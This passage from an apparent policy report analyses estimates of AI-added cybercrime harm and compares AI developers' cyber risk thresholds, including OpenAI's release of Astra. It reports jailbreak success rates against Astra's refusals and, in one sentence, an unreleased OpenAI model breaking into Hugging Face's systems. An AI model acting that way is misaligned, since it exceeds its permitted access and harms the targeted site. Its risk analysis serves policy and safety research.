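Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds only about $0.25 billion of harm from the most skilled attacks, or less than 0.4% of the total. These attacks include using zero-days against well-defended organisations, breaking in through suppliers and disrupting critical infrastructure. The researchers reason that these attacks need rare access, long-term stealth and a strategic purpose, which AI doesn't provide.

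These estimates cover attacks by less-skilled newcomers. For zero-days, AI adds 125 attempts to the existing 2,500, but only 1% of the extra attempts succeed, compared with 20% of the existing ones. That may be a fair guess about newcomers, but it doesn't cover an established APT that uses AI to run more operations.

If tactical work is half of an operation, such a group could run about 1.7 times as many operations. In Anterola and colleagues' baseline, the most skilled attacks cause $90 billion of harm a year. If there were 70% more of them and each did the same damage, the added harm would be $63 billion instead of $0.25 billion. That is too high as a forecast, because states have a limited number of valuable targets and limited reasons to sabotage them, but it shows that the assumption matters. Anterola and colleagues rate its importance as low because the most skilled attacks account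 for so little of the added harm, but they account for so little only because of the assumption.

Attacks through suppliers test the model more directly. The model adds 35 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, or about one extra success every three years. Yet Anthropic described two AI-assisted break-ins at software suppliers in one report covering nine months. The attackers might have succeeded without AI, and neither break-in necessarily caused the $500 million of damage that the model assumes. Even so, the cases suggest that criminals can now carry out attacks that the model attributes only to more skilled groups.

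A dollar total may be the wrong measure of harm from espionage. The $500 billion estimate excludes the theft of intellectual property. If a foreign agency copies the design of a drone's vision system, the estimate includes the victim's cost of investigating the break-in, but not the value of the design or its effect on a war. A low figure for APTs in this model therefore doesn't mean that AI makes little difference to spying.

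### Updating the estimate when evidence changes

Both risk models need frequent revision. Murray and colleagues based their autumn 2025 results on AI models that solved about half of Cybench. By July 2026 the best ones solved about 93% of it, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a measure because it could no longer distinguish between them.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) recommend Bayesian networks, which make estimates easier to revise. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that lead into it. Researchers can combine test results, records of attacks and expert opinion in the same network, and new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others.

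Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. AI can make phishing messages more realistic and personal, automate the websites and accounts behind them, and increase the number sent, but it can also help defenders filter out the messages. A small invented network shows how such effects combine when an attacker sends either generic or tailored messages. The click rates below come from the study that CivAI cites, and the other numbers are made up.

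| | Generic message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the spam filter | 20% | 40% |
| Recipient clicks, if it arrives | 12% | 54% |

Without AI, tailoring takes so long that only 5% of the attacker's messages are tailored. The chance that any one message leads to a click is

**0.05 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 3.4%**

If AI raises the tailored share to 60%, the chance becomes 13.9%, about four times as high. If defenders then improve their filters so that only 10% of tailored messages get through, the chance falls to 4.2%. This removes most of the attacker's advantage, although the messages are as persuasive as before.

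Investigators can also use the network to estimate the chance that AI was behind a phishing message that someone clicked on. Suppose half of all phishing messages come from attackers who use AI in this way, and an employee clicks on one. The chance that AI was behind it is 13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 3.4), or about 80%. An investigator could then revise that figure using other evidence, such as the style of the message. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but they simplified theirs to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. It can't use evidence about one stage to revise the estimate for another.

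The result depends on the inputs. If AI raises the tailored share to only 30%, the chance of a click is 8.2% instead of 13.9%. An experiment can measure how many people click on a tailored message, but only records of real attacks can show how many tailored messages criminals send. If someone treated the survey result that 84% of ransomware victims had faced AI-assisted attacks as a measured rate and entered it into the network, the answer would look precise but could be badly wrong.

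A click doesn't necessarily cause a loss, either. To estimate harm, the network also needs variables for whether the attacker gets a password, moves through the company's systems and makes money. Those stages matter more as attackers shift their use of AI from phishing to work inside those systems, as the users whose accounts Anthropic banned had begun to do.

### Why the 2026 figures can't settle the total

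The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. At that success rate, and with the doubling that Anterola and colleagues assume for models anyone can download, their formula predicts about $106 billion a year in added harm, which would be a 21% increase in the global cost of cybercrime. In principle, this prediction could be checked against what happens.

No count of cybercrime is accurate enough to detect such a change, because the upper estimate of the cost without AI is ten times the lower one. Security companies' figures for October 2026 disagreed widely. Sophos' ransomware survey found higher recovery costs but lower ransoms, whereas the formula holds the damage per successful attack constant.

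Insurers could provide a better test by tracking a fixed group of customers. If they recorded the number of break-ins, the cost of each and the attackers' methods, researchers could check each factor separately. Researchers would still need to estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

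## Where intolerable cyber risk begins

AI companies have to decide how much added risk is too much, even though nobody can measure it well. Most use a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw without help. The alternative is a risk threshold, which is defined by the likelihood and size of harm.

A company can check a capability threshold by testing the model. To check a risk threshold, it also has to estimate who will use the model, whom they will attack and what each attack will cost. But a risk threshold can reflect how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would add over 400 times as much harm if anyone could download it as if only vetted customers could use it, although its abilities would be the same.

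In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to name the point at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless they adequately reduced it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the EU also announced that they would define such thresholds. The companies could base theirs on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people would use the model. Outsiders were supposed to be able to check the thresholds, since the pledge adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

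Because of the word "unless," a company that crosses its own line can still release the model without breaking its promise, as long as it reduces the risk first.

### What each developer's line measures

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists the cyber risk thresholds of the large AI companies that belong to the forum, an industry body. The table groups these thresholds by what they measure. The entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft date from January 2026. OpenAI still used its definition of Critical in September, and Anthropic has since dropped its threshold.

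| What the line measures | Developer and level | What a model must do to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Help to less-skilled attackers | Amazon | Enable someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Help to less-skilled attackers | Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Help to novices or experts | Microsoft, Critical | Help a novice find and exploit major flaws, or enable a well-funded expert to attack well-protected targets in new ways |
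| Autonomy | OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Autonomy | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
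| Autonomy | Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Take over a well-protected company network automatically, or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them |
| Damage | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Damage | Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

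In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic mentioned the ability to enhance or automate destructive attacks but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the policy still has no cyber threshold, even though cyber accounts for more of the changes in the company's latest risk report than any other subject. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic describes levels of cyber risk in a separate compliance document but does not explicitly link them to thresholds.

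Most of the other lines combine two ideas: help for people with little expertise and fully automated attacks. The companies agree much less on how much help is too much. Amazon's line refers to "material" help and Google's to "sufficient" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer still has to judge what such words mean.

Jackson and colleagues also object that these lines treat danger as a yes-or-no matter. For example, Mythos Preview first finished AISI's test network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Meta's line depends on whether a model can exploit flaws "reliably", and three in ten may not qualify. But a criminal who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can profit from a success rate of 2%. A useful line would have to specify the success rate, the budget and the skill of the person using the model.

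Some developers have set no threshold for intolerable cyber risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither published a safety framework nor promised one when Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, published in January 2026. The FBI later found that attackers mostly ran the hacking tool Artex on DeepSeek's models.

### The few lines with numbers

Magic, a company that builds AI for programmers, would treat a model as critical if it cut a malicious expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least ten times. Its policy also covers a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Meta describes its zero-day threshold in terms of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or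 $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, suggested rating a model High if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

The twofold test would probably have triggered early. Anthropic's estimate for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025 implies that people got through the tactical work nearly seven times as fast with AI. In RAND's trial, however, novices with a chatbot finished challenges 2.2 times faster and technical participants only 1.4 times faster, and both differences could have been due to chance. A company could therefore have passed or failed the same model depending on whom it tested. Even so, the test measured how much more a competent team gets done when people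 and AI work together, which most of today's thresholds leave out.

### Acting before the risk becomes severe

Companies need to act before they are certain that a model is dangerous, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. Raman and colleagues, at the Berkeley research centre CLTC, recommend acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, without waiting for a "severe" one. By "substantial" they mean more than merely detectable. A 10% improvement on a single measure might be detectable but tolerable, and they don't want to punish companies for running tests sensitive enough to find it.

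Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety. A company can provide one by comparing the threshold with the top of the uncertainty range rather than the average result. Suppose a company would not accept a model that raised novices' success by 25 percentage points. In RAND's trial, novices' gain on the easiest tasks averaged 18 points, but the true gain could be as high as 40. A company that looked only at the average would accept the model, while Raman and colleagues would run a larger trial because the range extends above 25.

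The margin should be wider for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. For some thresholds, Raman and colleagues would ignore safeguards because they consider nearly all current ones inadequate or unreliable.

They propose two lines specifically for cyber. A model would cross the first if it could help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. By that standard, several models crossed it in 2026. A model would cross the second if it changed attackers' methods faster than defences could develop.

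It is harder to say whether anyone has crossed that second line. Attackers exploited a WordPress flaw within two days of the fix, and many owners take weeks to install fixes, so defenders are clearly too slow in some cases. But the NCSC found that the AI agents behind the recent rise in attacks used familiar tools and weaknesses. Defenders may still be keeping up if only new methods count, but they probably aren't if using the same methods much faster also counts.

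### Why the choice of baseline matters

Whether a company finds that a model adds risk depends on what it compares the model with. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline is a "slippery slope", because each release makes the next one look less unusual.

Suppose each new model halves the cost of finding a zero-day. After four models, the cost has fallen sixteenfold. A company with a tenfold threshold like Magic's would find that the fourth model crosses it if it used the cost before AI as the baseline, but no model would ever cross it if the company compared each one only with its predecessor.

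Several companies' wording leaves room for this drift. Amazon counts only assistance beyond "publicly available research or tools". If those tools include open-weight models, the baseline rises whenever someone releases a better one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model, which has the same weakness unless the reference stays fixed. Google DeepMind's baseline is more stable because, according to Anterola and colleagues, it is what attackers could do "without generative AI".

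OpenAI has shown that a fixed baseline is practical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no baseline date for cyber.

A moving baseline is arguably reasonable when a company is deciding whether to release a particular model. If criminals can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Even then, the overall level of risk may be unacceptable. A company could report both comparisons, using today's tools to judge what its release would add and a fixed year to show how far attackers' abilities have grown.

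### Damage figures in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds determine which risks developers must manage, but they don't ban a model that could cause such harm.

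The California figure applies to losses from a single incident, not to a year's total. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to meet both the California law and the EU's code of practice, also covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident".

The second draft of the EU's code, from December 2024, asked developers to state when they would stop work because they could not keep a risk below an "unacceptable level". Jackson and colleagues also point to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, under which a risk may be intolerable if severe harm is already happening. That description would fit a steady stream of smaller attacks better than California's, but it gives no figure for when harm becomes severe.

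### From "cannot rule out" to general release in 27 days

OpenAI's thresholds have had the clearest test. Its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company had begun planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in February 2026.

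Six months later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had crossed the Critical line. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two events together led the company to slow down, including by pausing part of its training for two weeks.

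By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws on which the open-weight model Kimi K3 had scored 32%.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it wrote a new test with 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two zero-days.
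- Experts watched the model build an attack that took control of a computer when its well-protected browser opened a file.
- Astra also combined several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed".

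OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders planned for later. It also trained the public version to refuse more requests. In tests that used tricks to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success. That figure overstates the danger, because tricks tend to fail for the same reasons, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some answers after the model has written them. An attacker would also need much more than one useful answer to complete an attack.

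The release was consistent with the Seoul pledge, since OpenAI judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. It also shows that once a model crosses a capability threshold, the release decision still depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. The published definition of Critical includes no standard for judging that.

Anthropic made a more restrictive decision than OpenAI without a threshold. Its scaling policy no longer had a cyber category when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. So having a threshold didn't make a company more cautious in these two cases. OpenAI's threshold did make its decision easier to follow, because outsiders could compare the evidence with a definition published more than a year earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

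The definition may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI has now rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest level, so the current scale can't distinguish it from a much more dangerous successor.

### Many small losses

The legal figures were designed for disasters, and they mostly don't capture losses spread over many small organisations. Sophos put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million, so 589 victims would lose just over $1 billion. A single attack that hit them all could count as a catastrophe under the California figure, but if 589 separate attacks did the same total damage over a year, none would come close to the threshold. Similarly, if attacks on 60 hospitals each contributed to one death, the total would exceed 50 but no single incident would.

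Attacks through suppliers fall between these cases. After compromising a ConnectWise backup service, attackers tried to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 customers. If 27% of those attempts had succeeded and each victim had lost $1.7 million, the losses would have exceeded $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that this was one incident because it began with one break-in, or hundreds because each victim was breached separately.

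Many capability thresholds are based on whether a model can defeat well-protected targets. This leaves a gap, because organisations that skilled attackers once left alone are often poorly protected, and a model can endanger them long before it can break into a bank. For example, a gang could do a good deal of harm to small firms with Kimi K3, though that model might not meet a definition that requires the ability to defeat "hardened" targets.

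The same problem appears in OpenAI's version for regulators, which has three tiers. The lowest covers technical help with known attack methods, and OpenAI gives "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example. A model reaches the second tier if it can automate existing attacks and increase their number. That would probably cover the models behind agentic offensive frameworks such as Artex. But a model that helped thousands of criminals work somewhat faster, with a person still typing the commands, could stay in the lowest tier no matter how much total harm they did.

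Of the lines in the table, only Meta's third is clearly about damage spread across many victims, and it covers fraud and scams but not break-ins. Google DeepMind's could also cover such damage, if "severe scale" refers to the total across victims. Amazon's and Microsoft's lines on less-skilled attackers may cover it indirectly, since a model that makes novices capable will probably lead to many more attacks.

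Raman and colleagues think thresholds should cover small harms that compound as well as single disasters. They also note that damage a rich country or large organisation could absorb may be catastrophic for a poorer or smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether a threshold should apply when AI helps novices as a group enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders, or only when it helps one attacker carry out a very large attack.

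### A state group that runs ten times as many operations

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups such as APTs might use AI. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but accepts that they could do great harm. The 2026 cases weaken both reasons for leaving them out. The Russia-linked group GTG-20006 used AI for much of the work in attacks on more than 20 organisations, and international norms apparently didn't deter it from stealing email from a prosecutor's office.

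Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception because it mentions a "well-resourced and expert actor", but it applies only if AI enables that actor to use new strategies against well-protected targets. It wouldn't cover a group that used AI to attack ten times as many targets with its old methods.

OpenAI's High threshold suits this case better because it refers to bottlenecks that limit the scale of operations. To run ten times as many operations with the same staff, a group can spend only a tenth as many hours on each, so AI has to save 90% of the work. A model that did this would automate nearly everything, including the infrastructure and the reading of stolen files, and would almost certainly reach that threshold.

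OpenAI's High threshold is more likely to miss smaller multiples. A group can triple its operations if AI saves two-thirds of the work, even if people still direct every stage. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI may "massively boost humans" before it automates attacks, and that the threshold could miss this. OpenAI's wording is slightly broader than the objection allows, because "including by automating" leaves room for other ways of removing bottlenecks. The abandoned twofold test would have made it clearer whether such cases count.

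The version for regulators is narrower in one respect, because its second tier refers to substantial help for "small organizations", meaning small groups of attackers. Most models that helped a small group would also help an intelligence agency. But in the Hack The Box contest, experienced teams gained from AI agents and weaker teams did worse, which suggests that some tools may need experts to direct them. A model that needs expert direction could multiply a state's operations but do little for small groups.

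A threshold based on deaths or property damage would work even worse for espionage, since neither measures the value of stolen secrets. Hidden access to a power company causes no loss until someone uses it. The best remedy for small organisations is to add up losses over a year, but for APTs a threshold would have to measure how much more work a skilled team can do with AI.

### For and against a line based on harm

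A harm-based line has a large advantage over a capability line because it counts every way AI can make attacks worse, whether criminals make more attempts, succeed more often or choose richer victims. It also stays meaningful when models reach the top score on a test, as Astra did on ExploitBench.

But the estimates are too uncertain to show whether a model is above or below a given limit. Suppose regulators decided that AI must not add more than 10% to the $500 billion that cybercrime is thought to cost each year. The limit would be $50 billion. Anterola and colleagues estimate that models which can't finish The Last Ones add $49.9 billion, so those models would pass by 0.2%, but the inputs to that estimate are largely guesses.

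Applying the $1 billion threshold in the American laws to a whole year wouldn't work either. Every recent model in their calculation is at least 49 times over it, mostly because of phishing and other simple crime.

Several developers can also share responsibility for the same harm. If ten models each added $900 million a year in losses, none would exceed a limit of $1 billion, but together they would add $9 billion. A limit on the total would avoid this, though someone would then have to decide which company should hold back. If regulators waited for losses to be recorded, they would act only after people had been hurt.

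A compromise is to use a harm estimate to decide where the capability line should go. Anterola and colleagues intend their model for this purpose. In their formula, the two kinds of attack on large companies that depend on the range score add

**$30 billion × share of runs in which the model finishes The Last Ones**

If society would accept $10 billion a year of this kind of harm, a public model would reach the limit when it finished the range in one of three runs. The limit for an open-weight model would be one in six, because the researchers assume that harm doubles when anyone can download a model. Mythos Preview finished the range in six in ten runs, so it would be too dangerous to release publicly without further safeguards. Kimi K3 finished in one in ten and would be acceptable even as a download.

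Testers could check a model against such a limit in a few days, and critics could dispute each number behind it. If the $30 billion figure were double the true value, the limit for a public model would move from one run in three to two in three. The numbers are also easy to skew, so it matters who chooses them. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

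The compromise still depends on a good test. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single test and recommends checking several bottlenecks, including planning an attack, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges and attacking a well-protected target without help. From most of these checks, an investigator would learn more about APTs than about the gangs that threaten small firms, since gangs rarely need zero-days.

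### Whether cyber needs a line at all

Some of the arguments against a fixed line apply much more to cyber than to biological weapons. Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, so withholding a model can also hold back repairs such as Mozilla's fixes for 271 flaws in Firefox. Software makers can send out a fix in days or weeks, while defences against a new disease take far longer. For this reason, even Raman and colleagues, who favour strict thresholds, say it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction and take a more adaptive approach to cyber.

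*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. A company that offers its model only over the internet can then restrict or withdraw it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that a company can be careful without a written threshold.

That example is less reassuring as a policy, because careful judgement in April doesn't bind the company in December, when a competitor may have released something similar. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Without a defined level for cyber, outsiders can't tell whether the company has reached the point where it should pause.

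The argument from early warning also assumes that someone will notice the misuse. Large companies with security teams often will, but a clinic without technical staff may never learn that anyone copied its records, and spies work hard to hide from their victims. Early warnings are therefore least likely to come from small organisations and the targets of APTs. Even when a warning does come, the developer can't act on it once people have downloaded the model.
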